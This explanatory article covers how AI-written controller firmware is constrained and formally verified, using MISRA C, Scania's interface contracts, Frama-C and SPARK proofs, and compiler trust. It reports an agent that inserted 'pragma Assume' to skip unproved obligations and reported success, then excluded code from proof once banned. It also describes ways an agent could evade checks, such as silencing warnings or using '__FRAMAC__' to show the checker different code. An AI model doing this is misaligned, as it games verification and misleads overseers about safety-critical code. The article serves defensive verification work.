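Most firmware teams write ordinary C and then run a checking tool on it. Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification*, call MISRA C, which then had 175 guidelines, the most authoritative subset of the language. A team may break some of these guidelines if it authorizes and records each deviation. But even a recorded deviation leaves a gap in any guarantee that depends on the guideline. For example, one authorized recursive function could remove the stack bound for every function that calls it.

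AdaCore's *MISRA C* lists the rules of the 2025 edition and marks each one as decidable or undecidable. A tool can check the ban on the standard memory allocation functions by looking for their names, so that rule is decidable. The ban on recursion is undecidable because a program can call a function through a pointer whose value is set only when the program runs. About 50 of the 2025 rules are undecidable, including the ban on reading a local variable before the program has set it. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* explains that a tool can check an undecidable rule only in certain cases. A report with no violations of these rules therefore doesn't prove that the code obeys them.

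Holzmann avoids much of this problem by treating a loop as a violation if the tool can't establish its bound, even if the loop would stop. He also bans function pointers, so a tool can find any recursion from the function names alone.

Some languages build such restrictions in. SPARK, a subset of Ada, restricts pointers so that two names can't refer to the same changeable data, which makes programs easier to prove correct. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory after the program has released it. If an index runs past the end of an array, a Rust program stops with an error, called a panic, without touching the neighbouring memory. Stopping is usually the right response on a desktop computer, but a heater monitor that panics leaves the heater without its backup unless something else restarts the monitor or cuts the power.

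### Scania's rules for truck modules

Amilon and colleagues, from Scania's parent company and the KTH university in Stockholm, studied steering-fluid and gearbox modules at Scania that have to work alongside many others in the same computer. They wrote 17 rules about how a module may interact with the rest, based on Scania's coding standards and on faults that had appeared when language models wrote such code.

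Eleven of the rules cover control flow, meaning which functions run and in what order. A module may call only the outside functions that its contract permits, in the permitted order. It may not use function pointers, and other modules may call only its listed entry points. The other six rules cover data. For example, variables shared across a file must be private to that file and have a value before the program reads them. A module also may not contain hard-coded memory addresses, do arithmetic on pointers or convert pointers to other types, because it could then change another module's data without calling any function.

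The rules are the same for every module, but the permitted functions differ, so each module needs its own interface contract. In the language that Amilon and colleagues designed, a contract for the heater monitor could look like this:

```
module monitor {
  entry_functions: { void monitor_step(void) }
  entry_order: { }
  external_calls: {
    sensor.h: { int read_temp(void) },
    relay.h: { void heater_off(void) }
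  }
  external_call_order: { read_temp < heater_off }
}
```

The scheduler may call `monitor_step` and nothing else in the module. The module may call only `read_temp` and `heater_off`, and must call `read_temp` at least once before it calls `heater_off`. If `relay.h` also contains a function `heater_on`, a monitor that calls it breaks the contract.

The researchers' checker, VerNFR, is an extension of Frama-C. It reads the module and its contract, then searches the structure of the code for violations. So far it covers 12 of the 17 rules. It does not check the order of calls, because it would have to work out every sequence of calls the program could make. It would therefore catch a heater monitor that calls `heater_on`, but not one that calls `heater_off` before its first reading. Pointer arithmetic is also difficult to check, because Frama-C rewrites ordinary array accesses as pointer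 arithmetic before VerNFR can examine them.

In the steering-fluid module, the 35-line contract lists 12 outside functions and four limits on the order in which they are called. In the gearbox module, which blocks two valves when the engine might overspeed, the contract lists 13 functions and one such limit. Writing each contract took about a day of the two person-weeks spent on each module. The researchers could copy the list of calls from existing code, so a contract for a new module would probably take longer.

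The Scania engineers' own code passed VerNFR and the proofs, but both modules failed the full set of checks because another tool, Cppcheck, reported violations of MISRA C. In the gearbox module, these were four missing pairs of braces and two assignments between mismatched numeric types. In the steering module, all the violations were in shared header files. The researchers think they reflect Scania's own adaptations of MISRA C and do not necessarily make the code unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two language models, wrote gearbox code that passed every check.

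All six of the reported modules from language models passed VerNFR, including two that Sonnet wrote without seeing the interface contract. The researchers suspect that the function names in the header files gave Sonnet enough clues. Because VerNFR rejected none of the modules, the trial doesn't show how often it would catch a bad one. Three of the six were the steering-fluid modules that the prover could not verify, so passing the interface rules doesn't establish that code works.

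### Why every rule has to make mistakes

No tool can accept exactly the programs that behave well. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program will ever call `heater_on()`. For any program Q that doesn't call it, we could write a new program that runs Q and then calls `heater_on()`. The new program makes the call only if Q finishes, so the tool could determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so no such tool can exist.

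The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all. But even 2 kilobytes of memory have 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible states, a number with more than 4,900 digits.

A rule that a tool can always decide must therefore reject some good programs or admit some bad ones. A ban on the name `heater_on` anywhere in the file rejects this harmless line:

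```c
if (0) heater_on();     /* never runs */
```

If the tool looked only for direct calls, it would accept this line but miss calls through a function pointer. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a constraint should put soundness first, even if it rejects some valid programs. This makes especially good sense for agent-written firmware, because a rejection only means that the agent has to try again.

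### Obeying the rules without doing the job

The easiest way to satisfy the heater monitor's interface contract is to do nothing:

```c
void monitor_step(void) { }
```

This monitor always terminates, uses almost no stack, calls nothing forbidden and breaks none of Scania's 17 rules, but it never shuts off the heater. Rules about the form of code mostly limit what a program may do, so a program that does nothing can pass. MISRA includes a disclaimer that following its guidelines does not in itself ensure error-free software.

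A small experiment at Middle East Technical University in Ankara shows the same gap in code from language models. For *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) asked six AI tools in December 2025 to write two common C routines, three times each, in full compliance with MISRA C. The harder routine, COBS, encodes data without zero bytes so that a zero can mark the end of each message.

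On COBS, Claude averaged one MISRA violation per program, the fewest of any tool, but only one of its three programs worked. The other two added extra zeros. ChatGPT averaged 5.3 violations, partly because it also wrote an unrequested decoder, and all three of its programs worked. Microsoft Copilot averaged about 15 violations, and two of its three programs worked.

Öztop sees a trade-off between compliance and working code, but three programs per tool are too few to establish one. The results do show that a low violation count is no evidence that a program works. The counts also depend heavily on the choice of rules. About half of the COBS violations were of a single rule, that a function should have only one exit point. MISRA's 2025 edition no longer applies this rule, according to AdaCore's list, and Holzmann declined to require it in 2006.

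The prompts in this experiment only requested compliance, and no tool fully complied on COBS. Better methods can reduce violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes one such reduction, in an experiment with four models on 26 C++ tasks. But even an 83% reduction leaves some violations, and the termination and stack arguments hold only if every program obeys the rules.

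### Escape hatches

Most practical languages let programmers step outside the rules. If address 0x40020014 controls the heater's relay, this line of C can switch the heater on without calling any function:

```c
*(volatile unsigned *)0x40020014 = 1;
```

VerNFR would catch it, because one of the rules it checks bans hard-coded addresses. If an agent calculated the same address from another pointer, it would break the rule against pointer arithmetic, but VerNFR does not yet check that rule. C compilers also accept inline assembly, machine instructions embedded in the program as text, and many tools that check C don't analyze them. MISRA C requires programmers to isolate assembly code and advises them to document it, but doesn't ban it. Rust's `unsafe` keyword lifts some of the compiler's restrictions on a block of code.

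Firmware can't avoid these features altogether, because some part of it has to control the hardware. Engineers can confine them to a few small drivers and ban them in everything the agent writes. The guarantee then depends on the drivers too. Unless the chip has hardware that protects one module's memory from another, a faulty driver can overwrite `count` and cause even a monitor that obeys every restriction to fail.

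The agent must also be unable to switch off the rules. Many checking tools let programmers silence a warning with a special comment, which is useful for recording deviations but would let an agent exempt its own code. Conditional compilation, which includes or leaves out lines depending on a setting, can do more damage. Frama-C defines the name `__FRAMAC__` whenever it reads a file, so an agent could use that name to present harmless code to Frama-C and different code to the compiler. Holzmann restricts conditional compilation for a related reason, which is that ten such switches can produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of a program. A manufacturer can close these gaps by keeping the rules, contracts and tool settings where the agent can't edit them, ignoring comments that silence warnings, and checking the exact text that the compiler receives.

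### A restriction in daily use: eBPF

Linux has relied on this kind of restriction for years. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or take it over, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks every program before it runs, and the user who wrote the program cannot override the result.

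The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and works out the range of values each variable could have. It rejects programs that might read or write memory outside their limits, call functions not on a permitted list, or run forever. Each program gets only 512 bytes of stack. At first the verifier rejected all loops, but since 2019 it has accepted those it can show will end. It also rejects a program, even a harmless one, if checking it requires examining more than a million instructions. Programmers often have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

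The verifier has had serious bugs. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it could miscalculate a value's range after certain 32-bit operations. He wrote a program that the verifier accepted as safe but that could read and write the kernel's memory, and he used it to take control of a computer at a hacking contest. The next year he reported a similar mistake in its handling of three other operations. In 2023, Google's tool Buzzer found another serious bug, in the shortcut that lets the verifier skip paths it treats as equivalent to ones it has already checked.

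Buzzer generates large numbers of eBPF programs and looks for any that the verifier wrongly accepts. An agent's repeated attempts to pass the verifier could trigger a bug of this kind by accident. Many Linux distributions now block ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, so they no longer rely on the verifier alone to keep out harmful code.

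## How is AI-written controller code proved correct?

An empty `monitor_step` follows every rule about the form of code, but it never shuts off the heater. To rule out such programs, an engineer must write down what the code has to do, and a tool must prove that the code does it. For a small function, a reader can follow the whole proof by hand.

### A contract for the counter

So far, the heater monitor has reset its count to zero at every normal reading. Suppose its designers switch to the method of Scania's timed monitor, so that a normal reading only lowers the count by one. The counter stays between a lower limit `min` and an upper limit `max`, here 0 and 50. Fifty high readings in a row still bring it to 50 from any starting value, so the deadline is the same as before. An engineer writes the contract below in ACSL, and an agent writes the function under it:

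```c
#include <limits.h>

/*@ requires INT_MIN < min <= counter <= max < INT_MAX;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  min <= \result <= max;
    ensures  hot != 0 ==> \result == (counter < max ? counter + 1 : max);
    ensures  hot == 0 ==> \result == (counter > min ? counter - 1 : min);
*/
int update_count(int hot, int counter, int min, int max)
{
    int next;
    if (hot) next = counter + 1;
    else     next = counter - 1;
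    if (next > max) next = max;
    if (next < min) next = min;
    return next;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the counter lies between the two limits and that both limits lie strictly inside the range of C's `int` type. The `assigns` line is a frame condition, which lists the memory the function may change. This function may change nothing its caller can see. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions, where `\result` stands for the returned value and `==>` means "implies". Without the last two postconditions, a function that always returned `min` would meet the contract.

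Whole numbers in ACSL have no largest value. In C, an `int` on most 32-bit chips has a maximum value of 2,147,483,647 (`INT_MAX`), and the C standard does not define what happens when a calculation exceeds it. The proof must therefore also show that no calculation in the function exceeds `INT_MAX`.

### Working backwards through the code

Frama-C's WP plugin starts at the end of a function and works towards the beginning. Take a statement S and a condition R that should be true after it. The weakest precondition, written wp(S, R), is the least demanding condition that guarantees R if it is true before S. Three rules are enough for this function:

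- Assignment: wp(x = e, R) is R with e in place of x, together with the condition that calculating e does not overflow.
- Sequence: wp(S; T, R) = wp(S, wp(T, R)).
- Branch: wp(if (b) S else T, R) means that wp(S, R) holds if b is true and wp(T, R) holds if b is false.

Start with the postcondition that the result lies between `min` and `max`. The comments show what has to be true at each point, and the calculation runs from the bottom up:

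```c
    /* if hot:     min <= max and counter + 1 <= INT_MAX */
    /* if not hot: min <= max and counter - 1 >= INT_MIN */
    if (hot) next = counter + 1;
    else     next = counter - 1;
    /* min <= max */
    if (next > max) next = max;
    /* min <= max and next <= max */
    if (next < min) next = min;
    /* min <= next <= max */
    return next;
```

When `next` is below `min`, the last `if` sets it to `min`, and the condition becomes min ≤ min ≤ max, which needs only min ≤ max. Otherwise, the `if` changes nothing, so next ≤ max must already be true. Together, the two cases require min ≤ max and next ≤ max. The preceding `if` ensures next ≤ max, which leaves only min ≤ max. The addition and subtraction at the top then introduce the two overflow conditions.

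WP now has to show that the contract's precondition implies everything in the top two comments. Engineers call each such claim a proof obligation. That min ≤ max follows from min ≤ counter ≤ max. The overflow obligation for a high reading takes two steps:

counter ≤ max and max < INT_MAX, so counter < INT_MAX.

These are whole numbers, so counter + 1 ≤ INT_MAX.

The remaining postconditions also have short proofs. If the reading is high and the counter is below `max`, counter + 1 lies within the limits, so neither clip changes it and the function returns it. If the counter equals `max`, counter + 1 is too large, so the function returns `max`. The argument for a normal reading is the same, but uses the lower limit.

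WP passes the obligations to SMT solvers, programs such as Z3 and Alt-Ergo that analyze formulas over numbers and arrays. The solver searches for values that make the precondition true and the obligation false. Showing that no such values exist proves the obligation.

### What happens without the precondition

If the agent weakens the precondition to `INT_MIN < min <= max < INT_MAX && min <= counter`, the counter can exceed `max` and two proof obligations fail. The overflow check, which Frama-C lists as `signed_overflow`, requires counter + 1 ≤ 2147483647, which is false when min = 0, max = 50 and counter = 2,147,483,647. With the same bounds and a counter of 60, the postcondition for a normal reading requires 59, but the function clips its result to 50. A solver may return such values as a counterexample, or it may time out and leave the obligation unproved.

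The requirement that `max` be strictly below `INT_MAX` also matters, because if `counter` and `max` both equalled `INT_MAX`, the next high reading would make `counter` overflow. Compiled code often wraps an overflow to the most negative number, which the function would then clip to `min`, so the counter would fall from its limit to zero while the heater was still too hot. On a smaller chip whose `int` ends at 32,767, the engineer has to give Frama-C that limit, or the proof won't apply to that chip.

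### From one call to every history

A precondition moves work to whoever calls the function. The new monitor looks like this:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= count <= N;
    ensures  0 <= count <= N; */
void monitor_step(void)
{
    int hot = read_temp() > TEMP_LIMIT;
    count = update_count(hot, count, 0, N);
    if (count >= N) heater_off();
}
```

At the call to `update_count`, WP has to prove that `count` lies between 0 and 50. It then uses the contract of `update_count` instead of its body, so each function needs only one proof however many others call it. SPARK, the subset of Ada designed for proof, works the same way. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, says that analysing one subprogram at a time avoids exponential growth as software gets bigger. Every function needs a contract, though, including `read_temp`. Unless that contract's frame condition rules out changes to `count`, WP can't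 assume that `count` is still in range after the call.

Since `count` starts at 0 and every call that begins in the range also ends in it, `count` never leaves the range. A condition that survives every step like this is an invariant. Proving that the heater goes off takes a stronger one. Let `run` be the number of high readings in a row so far. The program has no such variable, but an engineer can add it as ghost code, which exists only for the proof and never reaches the chip. The invariant is:

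count ≥ the smaller of run and 50.

A high reading adds one to `run` and, unless `count` is already 50, one to `count`, so the inequality still holds. A normal reading sets `run` to 0, and the inequality holds because `count` is never negative. After 50 high readings in a row, `count` must therefore be 50, and the monitor calls `heater_off()`.

### Why loops are the hard part

The rules above deal with each statement once, but a loop can run its body any number of times. Suppose another version of the monitor keeps its last n readings in an array `t` and counts the high ones:

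```c
int high = 0;
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
    loop invariant 0 <= high <= i;
    loop assigns   i, high;
    loop variant   n - i; */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (t[i] > TEMP_LIMIT) high++;
```

WP can't work backwards through an unknown number of passes, so somebody has to supply a loop invariant. WP then generates obligations to show that the invariant is true before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the desired result when the loop ends. Here the desired result is high ≤ n, which follows from high ≤ i because i equals n when the loop ends. The `loop variant` is a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero, which proves that the loop stops.

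The proof needs the invariant `high ≤ i`, because the weaker `high ≤ n` is true on every pass but does not let the proof succeed. The solver has to check every state that the invariant allows, and `high ≤ n` allows `i = 0` with `high = n`, which never occurs in a real run. One more high reading from that state would make `high` equal to `n + 1`. The invariant `high ≤ i` excludes that state, and it holds after each pass because `i` grows by one whenever `high` does.

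An engineer often has to find an invariant stronger than the property being proved, and no algorithm can find one for every correct program. When a proof attempt fails, the engineer also may not know whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak.

### Cheaper tools with narrower guarantees

Proof from contracts, as in WP and SPARK, is called deductive verification. Two other methods need less human work.

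Abstract interpretation, the method behind Frama-C's Eva plugin, follows sets of possible values through a program, much as the eBPF verifier does. If `count` starts between 0 and 50, then `next` lies between −1 and 51 after the first `if`, and the two clips bring it back to between 0 and 50. This proves that nothing overflows, without a contract for `update_count`. But ranges alone don't show that a high reading raises the counter by exactly one. They also don't record how variables relate to each other. In the array loop, a tool that tracks a separate range for `high` may fail to establish that `high` can't exceed `i`, and will then warn of an overflow that can't happen.

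Bounded model checking explores every execution up to a fixed length. A tool such as CBMC, which checks C code, copies each loop's body k times, turns the result into a formula and uses a solver to search for an input that violates a property. If the solver finds one, the engineer gets a concrete failing run. Otherwise, the property holds for all runs with up to k passes through each loop. This proves the property for every possible run only if the tool also shows that no loop can exceed k passes.

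The uncapped 8-bit counter in the heater monitor wraps at the 256th high reading, so a check of 100 calls from start-up misses the fault, while a check of 256 calls finds it. If the engineer lets the check start with any value of `count`, one call is enough to reveal the jump from 255 to 0. The engineer makes these choices in the harness, a small program that prepares the inputs and calls the code under test. Harnesses often need assumptions to exclude impossible states, but a wrong assumption can hide a fault. For example, if the harness assumed that `count` never exceeds 50, a one-call check would miss the wrap.

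| Method | What a clean result guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive verification (Frama-C WP, SPARK) | The code meets its contract for every permitted input and any number of loop passes | Contracts and loop invariants; some correct code stays unproved |
| Abstract interpretation (Frama-C Eva) | None of the checked run-time errors can occur for any permitted input | False alarms that someone has to investigate |
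| Bounded model checking (CBMC) | No checked error occurs within k loop passes, under the harness's assumptions | A harness for each component; solver time can grow steeply with k |

### The agent's loop: draft, prove, repair

Specialists used to spend weeks writing contracts, invariants and ghost code, and agents can now do much of this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how two agents wrote security software in SPARK at the German company secunet. The human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents' modules.

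The agent starts from a standard or a plain-language description. It writes tests and contracts, then the code with its loop invariants and ghost code. It compiles the program and runs the tests and GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool. For each obligation that GNATprove can't prove, the agent looks for the cause. The code may be wrong, a contract or frame condition may be missing, a loop invariant may be too weak, or the prover may be unable to find the proof. The agent tries simple repairs first, such as a tighter type or a more exact precondition, and gives the solvers more time only if those fail.

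If WP can't prove that the heater's counter won't overflow, the agent might add `counter <= max` to the precondition. That repair is sound because WP will then check that every caller meets the precondition. The same kind of repair would be less safe in `monitor_step`, because no proof covers the scheduler that calls it, so the added precondition would be an unchecked assumption.

After each project, the agent updated an instruction file with what it had learned about SPARK proofs. The solvers could not prove a few of the obligations, so the agent wrote those proofs step by step in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and saw no change in quality.

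In all, GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, including 5,039 for a component written by a person. For most modules, the proofs establish only that no run-time error can occur. For one encryption scheme, supervising the AI took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in time but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case.

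The agent also cheated in an early project. When it could not prove some obligations, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a claim without proof, and reported success. After the supervisor banned this use of the command, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. Exclusions could not be banned completely because code that interacts with the operating system legitimately needs them, so Philipp relied on written instructions and human review. A manufacturer could also have a script list every assumption and exclusion for a person to approve, which would at least make them hard to overlook.

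Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* reports that most of the time in long agent sessions on a SPARK project went to the prover, which is probably much cheaper to run than a large language model. A full proof run of the secunet software takes hours.

### Generating C from a contract

Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024) built an early version of this loop for C, called *VeCoGen*. They took 15 small problems from programming contests and wrote an ACSL contract for each. A language model received the contract, an English description and an example, and produced ten candidate programs. Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met the contract. If every proof failed, the tool returned a candidate that passed the most tests to the model with the error messages, for up to ten rounds.

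GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model then, solved nine of the 15 problems at the first attempt and 13 after repairs. GPT-4o solved 14, and Llama-3.1-70B solved all of them. GPT-3.5-turbo also solved 12 when it generated 100 candidates without feedback, so repair was not the main reason for its success. The English description mattered more, because the model solved only eight problems when given the contract alone.

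These problems were much easier than most firmware. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues chose only problems that a single function without loops could solve, partly because loop invariants would have needed manual work. They also note that automotive standards restrict loops. In one of the two unsolved problems, the model kept writing loops although the prompt forbade them.

Real truck modules are harder to verify. Earlier Scania studies, as Amilon and colleagues summarize them, produced automotive code that compiled and that a prover could verify partly or fully. In their own trial, Frama-C timed out on the models' steering-fluid code. Length alone does not explain the timeouts, because although Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 180 lines, twice as many as Scania's engineers, GPT-4o wrote 83, slightly fewer than the engineers.

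The contracts also took a lot of work to write. For the steering-fluid module, they ran to 236 lines of ACSL for 88 lines of C, including contracts for the outside functions it calls. Amilon and colleagues needed ghost variables to model the truck's shared database, and they struggled because the written requirements were poor. They could check what a requirement meant by looking at the engineers' code, which an agent writing a new module can't do.

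Models have also had little ACSL to learn from. Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *CASP*, searched 25.7 million C files from public code collections and found 2,958 with ACSL. Of the 1,180 that needed only the standard libraries, Frama-C verified 292 unchanged. Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed 177 of the remaining 888, given each file's unproved obligations and up to seven attempts. SPARK was no easier for models of that generation. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, removed annotations from SPARK programs, and GPT-4o restored correct ones in 50.7% of cases.

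### Frame conditions

A contract can pass the prover and still be useless to callers if its frame condition is incomplete. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds the first two numbers in an array and stores the sum at an address chosen by the caller. If the array holds 3 and 5, the function should store 8. But if the caller passes the address of the second number, the function copies the 3 over the 5, then adds 3 and 3 and stores 6. An existing tool, Preguss, had generated a contract for this function that Frama-C proved in full. The contract still permits the faulty call because it lacks a precondition that the array and the target address do not overlap.

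AutoFraming uses ordinary program analysis to find frame conditions. It works out which memory a function reads and writes, which pointers must not overlap and which inputs can affect each written value. It turns these facts into ACSL clauses and gives them to a language model, which writes the rest of the contract. When a proof fails, the model may revise the contract. AutoFraming restricts this search over contracts, rather than over code, by accepting a revision only if it keeps the frame conditions at least as strong, proves something new and loses no earlier proof.

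On 84 functions from real C programs, including parts of the embedded operating systems Contiki and Atomthreads, AutoFraming produced correct frame conditions for 78 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2. Preguss did so for 28, although Frama-C proved 94% of the obligations from its contracts. A high proof rate is therefore weak evidence that a contract is complete. When Zhou and colleagues let the model itself translate the analysis into ACSL, the number of correct results fell from 78 to 54, about as many as a model produced when it received only error messages.

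The benchmark leaves out functions whose contracts need definitions an expert would have to write by hand. AutoFraming also derives contracts from existing code, so the contracts describe what the code does, including its mistakes. That suits supporting functions such as `read_temp`, whose frame condition is needed for the monitor's proof, but the monitor's own contract has to come from the safety requirement.

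### Harnesses for bounded model checking

Language models can also write the harnesses. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolchain that first ranks a project's functions by complexity and likely vulnerability. A tool based on a language model then writes a harness for each, and CBMC checks many of them in parallel. On 192 functions from RIOT, an operating system for small connected devices, the toolchain cut the time from 288 hours to 30, or a little over nine minutes per function. It also sorted 147 reported memory-safety violations by severity. A person still has to examine each report, because it can come from a real fault or from a harness that allows an impossible input.

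*AutoSOUP* (2026) also generates memory-safety harnesses automatically, and was evaluated on four embedded operating systems. It records the loop bounds and the assumptions about surrounding code that each result depends on, so a reviewer can check them. *HarnessLLM* (2026) uses language models to write harnesses for Rust.

### How fast the proofs have improved

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine models to write programs and proofs for most of them, a task they call vericoding. The models worked in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a proof assistant that requires more detailed proofs. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the error messages after each failure.

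| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The Dafny success rate is a poor guide to how well AI would do on firmware. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, like those in ACSL, so a Dafny program can leave out the overflow proof that took much of the work on `update_count`. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, which Bursuc and colleagues name as a probable reason for Verus's lower rate. Their tasks also typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so some successes were easier than intended.

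The experiment used stronger safeguards against cheating than written instructions. The models could fill in only marked gaps and could not edit the specification, and a script rejected commands that switch off the prover. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding an English description to the formal specification did not significantly improve results, unlike in the VeCoGen experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo.

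These rates are now out of date. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their proof annotations, the best result had already risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. By April 2026, agents were completing proofs far longer than any in the vericoding tasks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. It also describes how a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled machine code of 123 open-source libraries.

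Progress on control software has been less even. SPARK users distinguish levels of proof, including Silver for the absence of run-time errors, Gold for selected key properties and Platinum for full functional correctness. In July 2026, an engineer at AdaCore used an agent on the guidance and control code of a simulated Mars rover. The agent reached Silver without help and wrote the Gold contracts itself, but its Gold proofs had mixed results. In another trial at AdaCore, an agent translated part of OpenUxAS, a software platform for unmanned aircraft, from C++ into SPARK, but automatic proof got "not very far".

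In October 2026, AdaCore reported that AI had written and proved Platinum-level code for the encryption method AES and two related algorithms, with no human guidance. The AI worked from formal specifications published by the US National Security Agency. An encryption standard defines the right output for every input, whereas a controller's requirements often start out as vague as those for the steering-fluid module. The lack of a precise specification may now be a bigger obstacle for AI-written controllers than proving the code.

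### GNAT Foundry: a vendor's version of the process

AdaCore now markets this way of working as a product, GNAT Foundry, which its post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 26, 2026) describes as a combination of AI code generation, SPARK proof and requirements. In the post, AdaCore argues that no one should trust AI to write their code and promises that GNAT Foundry "proves every line". The work was divided the same way at secunet, where the agent wrote the code and GNATprove checked it.

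The promise comes from a company that sells the prover, and "every line" does not specify which property would be proved. A proof at Silver level would rule out only run-time errors. A buyer would need to know which level each module reached, who wrote and reviewed its contracts, and which code the proof did not cover.

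## How much real software have AI-written proofs covered?

Before AI agents wrote proofs, verifying a few thousand lines of code could take experts many years. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers spent about two person-years building it and about twenty verifying it, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 to one. At twenty person-years per 8,700 lines of C, an expert would need about ten weeks to verify Scania's 88-line steering-fluid module.

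In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would change the economics of formal verification. By November 2026, agents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written millions of lines of proof about widely used software. Both companies proved properties of compiled machine code instead of source code, so the proofs do not depend on a compiler being correct.

### Why the compiler matters

The earlier proof of the heater's `update_count` was about C source code, but the chip runs machine code compiled from it. A miscompilation is a compiler bug that makes the two behave differently. Suppose `heater_off()` opens the relay by writing to a hardware address. If the compiler wrongly treats the write as having no effect and removes it, the proof about the C code still holds, but the heater stays on.

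The C keyword `volatile` forbids compilers from removing such writes. In 2008, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah tested thirteen C compilers and found that each miscompiled some `volatile` accesses. Regehr's group later built Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

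Agents can also search for programs that trigger such bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) started from known bugs in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust and many C compilers. For each bug, an agent had up to four hours to write a valid Rust program that LLVM would miscompile, and the study kept only the bugs confirmed by an actual run. An agent that rewrites firmware until it passes a source-level check might trigger a compiler bug by accident.

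### Three ways to stop trusting the compiler

One remedy is to prove the compiler itself correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did this for CompCert, a C compiler, using the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Let beh(S) be the set of everything a source program S might do, and beh(A) the same for the assembly code A that CompCert produces from it. If S never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, the theorem guarantees that

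beh(A) ⊆ beh(S).

If an engineer has already proved that everything in beh(S) has property P, everything in beh(A) has it too. This required a proof eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

In an unusually hard test of this theorem, Csmith found that early versions of CompCert generated wrong code, but the faults were in parts the proof didn't cover, such as the one that first reads the C source. After Leroy's group fixed them, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with this result. Its proof ends at assembly language, so the tools that turn assembly into the final file must still be trusted.

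A team that wants to keep its ordinary compiler can check the output of each compilation instead. STOKE's validator did this for short, loop-free instruction sequences. The seL4 team built a tool that handles a whole kernel. It translates each C function and its machine code into a common form, then uses solvers to prove that the two behave the same way. The team completed this for RISC-V, an open instruction set, in 2021. According to *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021), the check covers buggy and compromised compilers, as well as cases where the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers understood the C standard differently.

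The remaining option is to prove the machine code correct directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this also needs a simpler model, and that it works for any programming language and for handwritten assembly. But the proofs are longer, because machine code lacks the variable names, types and structure that make a C program easier to reason about.

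About ten years ago, an author at the security firm zkSecurity read a 2013 paper about proving assembly code and wanted to try the method, but the work of writing the proofs put them off. Now AI agents write both the RISC-V assembly and its proofs, and the project uses no compiler.

### How Anthropic and Theorem turned tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how the company and the verification firm Theorem had used Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Writing a formal specification for each library would have taken a lot of work, so the team used the libraries' existing tests instead.

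These were fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs them continuously for many open-source projects. Each one needs a harness that turns raw bytes into calls to the library. For the heater monitor, a harness could replace the sensor and the relay with simple stand-ins:

```c
int fake_temp, called_off;
int  read_temp(void)  { return fake_temp; }
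void heater_off(void) { called_off = 1; }

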